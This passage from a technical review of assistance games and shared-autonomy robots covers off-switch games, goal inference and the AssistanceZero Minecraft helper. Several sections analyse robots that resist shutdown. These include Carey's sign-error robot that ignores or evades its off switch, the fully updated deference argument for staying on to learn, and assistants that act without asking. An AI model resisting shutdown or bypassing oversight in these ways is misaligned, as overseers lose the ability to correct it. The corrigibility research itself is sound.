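- It can switch itself off. Both receive 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then lets it go ahead, for U, or switches it off, for 0.

A rational human allows the action only if U is positive, so waiting brings max(U, 0). A robot that doesn't ask has to choose between acting and shutting down on its average estimate, which brings max(E[U], 0). The gain from deferring is therefore

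Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This gain is never negative. max(U, 0) is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least E[U] and at least 0. If the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U, the gain is greater than zero.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. Asking is worth 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it is harmful, so deferring gains 4. This gain is calculated in the same way as the value of learning a user's goal, with the human's decision providing the information. The robot keeps its off switch because of this gain, without needing a rule that says it must obey.

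The argument requires the human's decision to depend on U. If the human pressed the switch at random half the time, the expected value of waiting would be only 1. The robot would have no reason to keep the switch, because a press would carry no information about U.

### When the human makes mistakes

Now let p be the probability that the action is worth +10, with p at least one half, and let the human misjudge it at rate e. Acting brings

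10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

If the robot defers, a good action goes ahead when the human judges correctly, and a bad one goes ahead when the human makes a mistake. Deferring brings

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

Deferring is better only if e is below 1 − p, the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted. The table shows how this changes with the robot's confidence.

| Robot's confidence p | Acting | Deferring, if e = 10% | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
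|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |

The human is equally reliable in every row, yet the robot stops deferring as it grows more confident. This is good if its confidence is justified. But if the robot believes p is 0.95 and the action is good only 70% of the time, acting yields 4 on average, while deferring would have yielded 6.

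Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a noisily rational human, who allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A higher β means a less reliable person. At β = 5, the person misjudges an action worth +10 or −10 about 12% of the time, but one worth +20 or −20 only 2% of the time. The robot then defers for longer when more is at stake, provided people really are more careful in such cases. The researchers' counterexample is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

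For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

π′ measures how much likelier the human is to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The first is the benefit of overruling that tracks the action's value, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

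A designer might therefore want to make the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In the researchers' simulations, the extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study robots that learn values from people's choices. They prove that when the human makes mistakes, a robot stays under supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty, which a model that outputs a single best estimate does not. They also find that a robot can underestimate people. Someone choosing between two options they cannot compare may choose differently each time, and the robot will interpret this as unreliability.

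### Obeying orders or inferring preferences

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the human can order any action at each step, and the robot then obeys or does something else. Each action's value is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed and distance, and only the human knows the weights. An obedient robot always follows the order, while an inferring robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the best action under that estimate.

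If the human never makes a mistake, the best inferring robot also obeys every time, because every set of weights that fits the orders makes the latest order the best action. If the human sometimes makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct, the best inferring robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one in every round, and eventually does better, which is only possible if it sometimes disobeys. As it learns, it comes to follow orders only when they are the best action. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from it, but they wait longer because their orders are weaker evidence.

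A robot with the wrong model can do worse than a blindly obedient one. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, this could happen when the model left out some of the features. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features still did better than the obedient one, and it obeyed more often than a robot with the correct model.

Extra features help because they give the robot more ways to explain an order. Suppose a robot arm carrying a glass can move at slow, medium or fast speed, and its model assumes that each step up in speed is better by the same amount or worse by the same amount. Medium speed is then never the best choice, so the robot never follows an order for it, however often the person repeats it. The person may want medium speed because the glass is full, but the model has no feature for how full the glass is.

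A robot's obedience also depends on how it infers the weights. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the weights that make the orders most probable, without using a prior. Milli and colleagues proved that it follows the first order whenever some set of weights would make that order the best action. A Bayesian robot may disobey that order because of its prior. Misjudging how often the human makes mistakes does not change the maximum-likelihood robot's behavior, because the error scales all the estimated weights equally and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

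The robot can use this to notice missing features. It obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one had it come first. If it often would not have, its list of features is probably incomplete, so it keeps obeying. In simulation, this robot did better than an inferring robot without this check when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

Milli and colleagues apply the lesson to assistive teleoperation, which usually assumes that the robot should help. They argue that simply following the person can be better when the robot's model is wrong. The model was wrong in the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues, where the arm kept moving the fork back to the wrong spot because the camera had misjudged the food's location.

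### A sign error in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a worse error. A risky action is worth 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe action is worth 1. In one robot in ten, a programmer's sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action regardless of what the human orders or what it learns, because it values that action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1. This loses 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative however well the human gives orders.

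Adding an off switch changes nothing if the robot decides for itself whether to respond, since the faulty robot ignores the switch for the same reason. Carey then tries several repairs:

- **Hard-coding the robot to shut down on request.** The human orders the safe action and presses the switch if the robot starts on the risky one. The average rises to 0.9. If the faulty robot can take a route on which the switch doesn't work, it does, and the average is negative again.
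- **Rewarding the robot heavily for shutting down.** Robots without the error now shut down too, so the average is zero.
- **Paying the robot exactly what it would have earned by continuing.** This works if avoiding the switch has a small cost. It fails if avoiding the switch brings a small benefit, such as spare parts.

Carey also shows how a robot could pass the test that Milli and colleagues propose. Suppose its software records a better action and a worse one as the same action. It predicts the human's orders perfectly during the trial period, then always carries out the worse one.

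These are constructed examples, and Carey chose the size of the loss. But they show why the theorem in the off-switch game is no substitute for a working switch, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's values are correct. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even if the rest of the software is wrong. Carey also recommends that the robot have no incentive to disable it. A joystick-controlled arm meets this last condition almost automatically, because its planner considers only gripper movements and its model of the world doesn't include a power switch, though a more capable assistant's model might well include one.

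### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot defers to the human only while it can learn something from the human's decision that it cannot learn another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. *Problem of Fully Updated Deference* develops this into a general objection to using uncertainty to make an AI accept shutdown.

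Suppose an AI considers two goals equally likely, and fully achieving the right one is worth 1. Guessing is worth 0.5 on average. If the AI lets people shut it down, they will pursue the right goal themselves and achieve 0.8, so allowing shutdown is better than guessing. But the AI may also be able to stay on, watch people until it knows the goal, and then achieve nearly 1. In that case it would do better to resist shutdown, and it can work this out before it has learned anything.

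Making the AI believe that it can't learn the goal from human behaviour does not solve the problem. If what people do is unrelated to the right goal, the AI has no reason to expect them to pursue that goal after shutting it down. Uncertainty that no observation can reduce doesn't help either, because the AI then maximises the average over the remaining goals, which works like a fixed goal.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) relays an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that if continued observation is certain to be harmless, nobody needs to stop it. If it might do harm, the AI has a reason to let people veto it, as with any other action. He added that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave the true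 goal zero probability. If the prior were only slightly wrong, and people got 99.9% of what they could have had, they would still do far better than on their own.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that, under any learning rule people currently know how to write, the average goal at that point would be far from what people want. An AI with a flawed rule would not let anyone correct the flaw, although nobody would need to shut down an AI with a perfect rule.

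According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky and Russell disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that no evidence can correct. The work of Milli and colleagues and of Carey supports Yudkowsky on this point, because a missing feature or a sign error is enough to produce such a model. Their work doesn't show how large the resulting loss would be, and Russell's last argument depends on the loss being small. A robot arm that is a centimetre off is a nuisance to someone eating, but a similar error in a system that can resist shutdown could be much worse.

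### When the assistant knows something the human does not

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an assistant may do best by not asking the human, even if the human is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

In their main example, an assistant has code that deletes some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case. Not running it is worth 0.

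| System version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human cannot tell which type of code it has. The human's best policy is then to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking about modern code. This raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well.

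Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is still optimal if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, even if neither knows the full situation. Between the extremes, the effect of information is hard to predict. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always asks if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

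This can happen because asking a question also conveys information. If the human knows that the assistant asks about only one type of code, being asked reveals the type. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) contains a similar case, in which asking and overseeing both carry a penalty. If the AI also asks about proposals it privately knows to be good, the human can no longer tell them from the bad ones. The human then either approves everything, which makes asking pointless, or shuts down good proposals.

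Better communication does not always increase deference either. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, always asking is optimal. But Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding a single message to a limited vocabulary takes the assistant from always asking to almost never asking.

Acting without asking is the best policy in these games by definition, so it isn't obviously a fault. The researchers reply that the payoff may not capture everything the human cares about. They leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Shared autonomy could produce one if a robot can sense that a bottle is too heavy to lift safely but the user can't.

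### Guarantees that do not depend on uncertainty

*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that deference based on uncertainty depends on how well calibrated the agent is and on what else it can learn from. Some recent proposals build deference into the agent's goals instead.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an assistant five objectives in order of priority: defer to the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. Their weights differ so much that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. The assistant therefore always waits for the human, regardless of what either of them knows or how often the human makes mistakes.

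In the file game, this rule would lower the average from 1.75 to 1 if the assistant could only ask. Nayebi's assistant can also send messages. If it says which type of code it has, the human can approve only compatible code, and the average rises to 2. This doesn't work when the assistant knows more than it can explain in the time available.

Nayebi also proves that deferring and being beneficial are independent. An assistant can defer every time and still do harm if the human approves bad proposals. The guarantee of benefit requires that shutting down is not harmful on average and that the human switches the assistant off whenever that is better on average. A toddler in a self-driving car would not meet the second condition. If the assistant learns its objectives from data, the proven upper limit on the probability of a violation grows in proportion to the errors in learning and planning.

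Benavoli and colleagues likewise give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an existing goal so that the agent accepts updates to that goal, even if it is certain about its reward. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether the requirement should be the same in all circumstances. It also drops the usual rule that an agent must not cause people to shut it down, because encouraging shutdown may be right when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe.

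### A joystick compared with a single veto

The off switch gives the human one decision about one large action, whereas a joystick user can correct a robot arm many times a second. The controller built by Javdani and colleagues updates 50 times a second, so an arm moving at 10 centimetres a second travels 2 millimetres between updates. If the arm turns the wrong way and the user takes half a second to react, it moves 5 centimetres in the wrong direction before the user corrects it.

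Repeated chances to object can make up for human error. Suppose a person fails to notice a harmful action 20% of the time. With a single chance to veto, one harmful action in five goes ahead. If the action has five stages and the person has an independent chance to notice at each, only about one in 3,000 goes ahead. But if they misjudge each stage of a good action equally often, they would also interrupt it at least once about two-thirds of the time. An interruption would end the task with an off switch, but wastes only a moment with a joystick. Real errors are not independent, though, and someone who has misunderstood what the arm is doing may miss the problem at every stage.

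Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, show why it matters that the robot stays on. In a game of 100 rounds, one action is worth −1 and another 1. The robot proposes the bad action first, and the human tells it to shut down. An optimal robot disobeys and stays on, because it can propose the other action in the next round. Adding a third answer, "wait", solves this problem, since the human can then reject an action without ending the game. A joystick lets the human give that answer, because pushing it in another direction rejects the arm's motion but leaves the arm running.

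Freedman and Gleave also argue that people judge small steps more accurately than long plans, which strengthens the case for deferring one step at a time. But giving feedback takes more effort as the number of steps grows, and an assistant that asks before it picks up each mug would be nearly useless. *The Oversight Game* (2025) therefore treats human oversight as a limited resource and studies when to use it. People who steer a robot arm with a joystick don't have to answer questions, but many of them find steering tiring too.

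Frequent correction also works only if the person can see the harm coming or undo it afterwards. A wrong turn toward the bottle is easy to see and reverse. If the arm tips a full glass too far, the water spills before the user can correct it, so the robot has to decide beforehand whether to ask.

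## A robot arm that returns control when no known goal fits

A user's pushes cannot add a missing goal to the robot's list, as the misplaced fork in the feeding study showed. They can even raise the probability the robot assigns to a wrong goal, because the probabilities of the listed goals must add up to one.

### Heading for an object that is not on the list

Suppose the robot's list contains a cup straight ahead and a bottle ahead to the left. The person steers right, toward a plate that the camera has missed. This is a poor move for either listed goal, so the robot's model gives it a probability of only 0.06 if the person wants the cup and 0.02 if they want the bottle. Starting from even odds, the new belief in the cup is

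(0.5 × 0.06) / (0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.75.

The robot reached the same belief in the first example of Bayes' rule, where the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.2. The calculation uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the belief doesn't reflect that the push is now ten times less likely under each goal.

Someone pushing at random in one of eight directions would push right with probability 0.125, which is higher than the probability for a person who wanted the cup. The table shows what happens as the person keeps steering toward the plate.

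| Pushes to the right | Belief in the cup | How many times likelier the pushes are at random than if the person wants the cup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 19 |

After four pushes, a predict-then-blend robot would take over and head for the cup. A hedging arm would start even sooner.

Belsare and colleagues tested how users experience this. Eighteen people used a joystick-controlled arm to grasp an object that stood behind and between two others. One version of the assistance included only the two front objects as possible goals. It used distance and agreement with the joystick instead of Bayes' rule to choose a goal, but it could still choose only between those two wrong ones. The arm kept switching between them, and one participant said it was "stuck in an infinite loop". The researchers think people could regain control only because the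 robot's share of control never exceeded 80%. Average frustration with this version was 5.28 out of 7, compared with 1.61 for direct control, and nobody preferred it.

### Measuring how well any goal fits

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, designed a robot that checks whether any of its goals explains the person's steering. They start from the noisily rational model, in which β stands for the person's reliability. Designers usually fix β in advance. Here the robot estimates it separately for each goal, and treats the result as its confidence that the goal explains what it has seen:

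β = tk / (2(λ + W))

W, the waste, is the cost of the path so far plus the lowest cost of finishing from here, minus the lowest cost from the start. Dragan and Srinivasa's predictor uses the same comparison. t is the number of time steps, k is the number of dimensions in which the robot moves, and λ is a constant that keeps β finite when W is zero. The estimate includes t so that it depends on waste per step, since anyone who steers for longer makes more small errors.

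The robot then finds the likeliest goal and sets its own share of control to

1 − min(1, 1/β).

For example, tk/2 is 15 after ten steps in three dimensions. If λ is 1 and the path has wasted 2 units for someone who wants the cup, β is 15/3 = 5 and the robot takes 80% of the control. If the path has wasted 19 units, β is 15/20 = 0.75 and the robot takes none. The same path might have wasted 29 units for someone who wants the bottle, which gives a β of 15/30 = 0.5, so the cup is still the better guess, but the robot doesn't act on it.

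Zurek and colleagues' robot defers when every possibility it has considered predicts the person badly. The misspecified shutdown models lacked this check. The robot in the off-switch game instead defers because it is unsure which of the possibilities it has considered is true. That reason barely applies to the robot in the plate example, whose belief in the cup is 0.99.

If β stays below a threshold for every goal, the robot asks the person to teach it the missing one. The person steers the robot through the task a few times without assistance, and the robot trains a neural network to assign costs to paths. As Zurek and colleagues describe it, training lowers the cost of the demonstrated paths and raises the cost of other paths to which the network currently assigns low costs. The robot adds the learned cost function to its list of goals and can then infer and assist with that goal like any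 other. Since a goal is a cost function, it can be a skill such as pouring as well as a place to reach.

### Tests with known and new goals

Zurek and colleagues first used expert data on a simulated seven-joint robot arm given two known goals. When the expert steered toward one of them, confidence in that goal rose and the robot gradually helped more. They then replayed an ideal path to a third goal that the robot had not been given. Belief in one of the known goals quickly reached 1, so a robot that set its share of control by belief would have taken over completely. Confidence in both known goals stayed low, so the confidence-based rule left the user in full control.

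Next, 11 people, most with a technical background, steered the simulated arm by keyboard. In separate tasks, they moved it to a known goal, moved it to an unknown goal, and poured from a cup at an unknown location. The researchers compared the new method with direct control and with a blending method that helped more as the arm approached the predicted goal. They measured effort by the number of key presses and error by how far the arm strayed from a path they had shown the participant.

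| Task | New method vs blending | New method vs direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal | about the same | less effort (p < 0.0001), less error (p = 0.0013) |
| Unknown goal and pouring, before teaching | less effort (p = 0.0005), less error (p = 0.005) | about the same |

Before the robot was taught a new task, the method's advantage was that it did not interfere with the person. Blending sometimes produced smoother motion during the pouring task, but only because it forced people to the wrong place, where they could not pour.

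Participants then gave five demonstrations of each new task. They needed less effort with the learned goals than with direct control (p < 0.0001). Accuracy and efficiency did not improve for the simple new goal, but the more complex pouring task benefited more. Five unassisted runs are a lot of work for someone who finds steering tiring, so teaching is worthwhile only for tasks the person will repeat often.

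Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that confidence may also be low when a very erratic user is heading for a known goal, because they may look like someone with a new one. A person with a severe tremor could therefore lose the robot's help just when they need it, and the study did not test such users.

### When a wrong explanation fits

The method grew out of research on robots that learn what people care about. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot could explain their paths using three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

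When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations made the robot highly confident of the right objective. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, an objective the robot had no feature for, its confidence was low for every objective it knew. But from a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the person was protecting the laptop. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence, because other participants had ignored the laptop.

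Bobu and colleagues expect such mistakes to become more common as robots consider more hypotheses, since a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong hypothesis that fits. A missing goal is also hard to detect when it is close to a listed one. In the feeding study, the fork's correct position was so close to a listed position that a path to the correct one would have been an almost efficient route to the listed one.

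Designers must still choose what a robot does after it detects a poor fit. Bobu and colleagues also studied people who push a robot to correct it during a task. Suppose someone pushes the arm to keep a mug upright, but the robot has no feature for tilt. A robot that tries to learn from every push may wrongly change how close it stays to the table. Their robot mostly ignores a push it cannot explain and continues with its plan. This avoids learning the wrong lesson, but the mug stays tilted. Zurek and colleagues instead designed their robot to give the person control when it has the same kind of evidence.

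### Searching for failures automatically

A robot can also become confident of the wrong goal even when the right one is on its list. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found a case where the arm got stuck at the nearer of two bottles. They designed their search to collect many different failures. A search for the worst case would probably just find a user who always steers the wrong way.

The MAP-Elites algorithm sorts scenarios into a grid by the distance between the bottles and the user's steering error. It starts with 100 random scenarios, then repeatedly picks a stored scenario and changes it slightly, keeping the slowest run found so far in each cell. After 10,000 runs, it had filled 63% of the grid, compared with 48% for random sampling and 39% for a standard optimisation method.

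The stuck arm is also a difficult case for situational confidence. A straight path to the far bottle is also an efficient path to the near one until the arm reaches it. If the robot then holds the arm there, the path remains efficient for someone who wants the near bottle, however hard the person pushes. Confidence in the near bottle could even rise with time, because the formula is based on the arm's actual path, which the robot helps to produce.

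*Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) made the search more efficient by training a neural network to predict how a scenario would turn out. The algorithm explores many scenarios with the network and simulates only the promising ones. It found failures of hindsight optimization even when the objects were far apart and the user steered almost perfectly, whereas MAP-Elites had found none in such scenarios with the same number of simulations.

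Bhatt and colleagues also searched for failures in a task like the one in the gift-wrapping study, where the robot should work on a different object from the person. In one failure, two objects stood behind the robot and one in front. The motion with the lowest expected cost took the robot to the front object while the person was reaching for it. The team recreated four failures with a real arm and a person copying the simulated user's movements. They consider such failures rare in practice. In both searches, the robot's list of goals always included the user's goal, so neither search tested what happens when that goal is missing.

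### Goal lists that change during the task

Some newer systems build the list of possible goals themselves. Belsare and colleagues mounted a camera on the robot's wrist and used standard vision software to count and locate the objects in view, each of which became a possible goal. In the task with the hidden third object, this version was faster and needed less joystick input than the one with the incomplete list (both p < 0.001). It was at most about 10% slower than a version given a perfect list. The researchers still told the robot where objects could go. In the three-object task, 38% of participants preferred direct control.

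In *GUIDER*, Kenny, Contreras and colleagues (2026) describe a system that looks for parts of a scene that the gripper could grasp, such as the handle of a water container. They tested it on recordings of one operator using a real arm to make tea, fetch medicine and pack belongings. The correct target was among the system's candidates in all 20 steps. On average, the system settled on it after 3.7 seconds, 49.6 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp it. After that, the prediction was correct 96.4% of the time, although this fell to 67.4% in one trial with small, similar tea bags. The operator could see the arm only through cameras, which may have slowed grasping and lengthened the lead time. Building the candidate list took nearly five seconds, and the system has not yet helped anyone steer the arm.

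A list of objects doesn't include everything a person might do with them. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to propose combinations of an action and an object, such as pouring pasta into a pot. It then queries a second model several times about which one the person intends. If enough answers agree, the robot suggests the action and waits for the person to confirm it. Otherwise it makes no suggestion and the person keeps steering.

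Thirteen able-bodied people used the system to control a mobile robot in three household tasks. They succeeded in 88.9% of trials, compared with 76.4% under direct control and 40% to 45% with two older methods of guessing the target. The answers can agree even when the intended action is not on the list, because they all come from the same set of candidates, so the person's confirmation is an important safeguard.

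Fu and colleagues use a language model to keep updating the list of goals. The model proposes goals until the estimated chance that its next proposal will be new is 5% or less. The list may still leave out what the person wants, because this estimate only measures how well the list covers what the model would propose. The robot therefore also compares the person's steering with the motion it would make for each goal. If the steering points more than 90 degrees away from all of these motions, the robot returns full control to the person, and the model takes the mismatch into account in its next proposals.

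Eleven of the 12 people who tried the system preferred it to direct control and two other methods, including CASPER. When the robot had no prepared skills for a task, users had to steer it through the entire first attempt. By the third attempt they all succeeded, because the robot had written and improved its own skills from their earlier steering.

The 90-degree test is loose, since someone steering 80 degrees away from the cup would still count as possibly wanting it. Fu and colleagues also limit the harm from such errors by capping the belief in any one goal at 0.95 and giving the robot only a tenth of the control, even when its confidence is high.

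## A Minecraft building assistant with too many goals to list

Fu and colleagues' robot could add goals to its list as it worked, but a list can't cover every house a person might want to build. In *AssistanceZero*, published in 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The task has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

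### A blueprint that only the player sees

The player and the assistant each control a character in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. At each step, they can move, do nothing, or place or break a block within reach. Neither can send messages. The player sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint. The assistant sees the blocks, both characters and who last changed each block, but not the blueprint.

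The team earns 1 point for each change that brings the structure closer to the blueprint and loses 1 for each change that takes it further away, whoever makes the change. People built the houses for an earlier study, and the researchers set some aside for testing. They wanted a task in which some kinds of help require more knowledge than others. An assistant can dig a foundation while knowing very little about the house, but it needs to know more to add the final decorations.

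### Predicting blocks instead of houses

The researchers first trained the assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error. The assistant learned to build almost nothing. Most of its early blocks were wrong and lost points, and the score also depended on what the player did, so it was hard to learn which of its own actions had helped. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, with an extra training signal for correct ones, helped a little. But the researchers warn that such a reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the player from building to do the work itself.

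Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level. A neural network takes in the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- the probability of each block type at each location in the finished house
- the probability of each action the player might take next
- a first guess at which of the assistant's own actions are promising
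- an estimate of the reward still to come

The first output makes 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses manageable because the network needs only 11,000 probabilities, one for each of ten block types (counting air) at each of 1,100 locations. These probabilities don't capture how the locations depend on each other. If a wall is either all wood or all stone, the network can give the two materials equal probability at each location, but it can't represent that the blocks must match. This omission matters little because the reward is a sum over single blocks and the network makes new predictions after every action. Once the player places one wooden block, the network can predict wood for the whole wall.

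The assistant then plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of the game. Each simulation has four steps:

1. The search picks an assistant action that looks good or that it has rarely tried.
2. It draws a player action from the predicted probabilities.
3. It works out the new arrangement of blocks and averages the reward over the predicted goals.
4. It repeats this until it reaches a situation it has not simulated before, where it uses the network's estimate of the remaining reward.

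After many simulations, the assistant favours the action that the search tried most often. The network updates its goal predictions within each simulation, so the plan, unlike one made by hindsight optimization, can account for what the assistant will learn from the player and when.

### A simulated player who builds like a person

Training takes far more games than people could play, so the assistant practised with a simulated player. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight simulated players and compared them with real people, who completed 80% of a house in ten minutes.

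Two of the simulated players tried to maximise reward, one of them roughly as a noisily rational person would. They completed at least 99% of the house in that time but predicted real people's actions poorly. Three others imitated recordings of five people, who had played 18 games, half of them with an expert human helper. These predicted people's actions well, but small errors accumulated, and none completed more than 41%. The last three combined imitation with tree search. The researchers chose one of these, which completed 75%.

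Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising players gave the worst help overall. The noisily rational model may be good enough for steering an arm toward a cup, but it seems to describe poorly how people carry out a long building task.

The simulated player does not change while the assistant trains, so the assistant learns the best response to a fixed kind of person, as in Fern and colleagues' model. The two therefore never develop a way of signalling to each other.

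### Results with simulated and real players

The table shows results on houses the assistants had not seen in training. The first three rows use a simulated player that only imitates people, and the last four use the one that also plans.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
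| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the player's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistant that predicts the player's next action works like autocomplete and builds only when it is confident of what the player will do. The researchers trained it further on recordings of the expert helper to make the imitating assistant. They had recordings of only nine games, so the imitating assistant's failure is weak evidence against imitation in general.

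Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Without knowing which assistant was which, they rated the imitating assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0 on a five-point scale of helpfulness. The houses were fixed in advance, so the study did not test people who decide what they want while building.

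### Whether the assistant hedges

The assistant helped in several ways that nobody had programmed. When the player outlined a house, it dug out the foundation. It finished a roof while the player worked on another part of the house. In one game it built the walls too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. The feeding arm in Javdani and colleagues' study couldn't learn this way because the correct position was missing from its list of goals, whereas the Minecraft assistant can represent a wall of any height.

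The search hedges by averaging reward over the possible goals. A wrong block loses as much as a correct one earns, so a block is worth placing if it is more likely right than wrong, much like fetching an ingredient in Fern and colleagues' kitchen game. Suppose three houses are equally likely. On average, a block that belongs to all three earns 1, a block that belongs to two earns 1/3, and a block that belongs to only one loses 1/3. The assistant should therefore start with the blocks the houses have in common.

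Hedging can do less here than with a robot arm, though, because an arm can head for a point between two objects, but no block is halfway between wood and stone. If a location has a 40% chance of being wood, 35% of being stone and 25% of being empty, any block the assistant places there will probably be wrong. In this game, the assistant hedges mostly by placing blocks where they are likely to be right.

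The assistant built some walls too high, which shows that it doesn't wait until it is certain. Breaking a wrong block earns back the lost point, so a planner that looks ahead could reasonably place some blocks that are more likely wrong than right. But the researchers did not report how confident the assistant was when it placed blocks, or compare it with a version that assumed the most likely house was the right one, so we can't tell from their results how much of its success came from hedging between possible houses.

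A simulated household helper shows clearer signs of it. In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) had a helper keep 20 guesses about a person's goal, such as setting a table or stocking a fridge. The helper valued each subgoal by the time its help would save, multiplied by the share of guesses that included that subgoal, and subtracted its own effort and any needless disturbance to the home. When it knew that the person needed plates but not which table they were for, it handed the plates to the person. This helper saved more time than one that acted on a single best guess, especially when the network that produced the guesses had little training data. Part of the advantage may come from a separate feature that discarded guesses that didn't fit the person's actions.

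### Averaging over goals or picking one

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, compared two ways for an assistant to act on the same belief about a person's goal, which it infers from the person's actions and instructions. In one set of puzzles, a simulated person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, and the assistant can fetch keys and open doors. One version of the assistant averages costs over the possible goals, as hindsight optimization does. The other picks one goal at random, according to the probability it assigns to each, and acts as if the person wanted that goal.

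In one puzzle, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two. One leads to both the blue gem and the green gem. The other is a quicker way to the blue gem, which the assistant thinks the person is more likely to want, but opening it puts the green gem out of reach. The averaging version opens the door that leads to both. The sampling version opens the risky door 66% of the time. If that figure is also the probability that the person wants the blue gem, and they otherwise want the green one, sampling leaves them without their gem in about 22% of cases (0.66 × 0.34).

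Averaging did better than sampling overall. In the gem puzzles, 97% of the help chosen with averaging was correct, compared with 91% for sampling, and plans were 9% longer with sampling. In simulated household tasks, the figures were 87% and 59%, and plans were 22% longer with sampling.

Averaging failed in one gem puzzle because the person had acted inefficiently, so the assistant inferred the wrong goal and confidently helped with that. Sampling sometimes picked the right goal by chance, but this is unreliable, since an assistant that gives the true goal a probability of 0.1 would sample it only one time in ten. Updating the assistant's belief as the person continued worked better, and the averaging version then chose the correct help in every gem puzzle. In one household task, however, the updating assistant and the simulated person kept reacting to each other without making progress.

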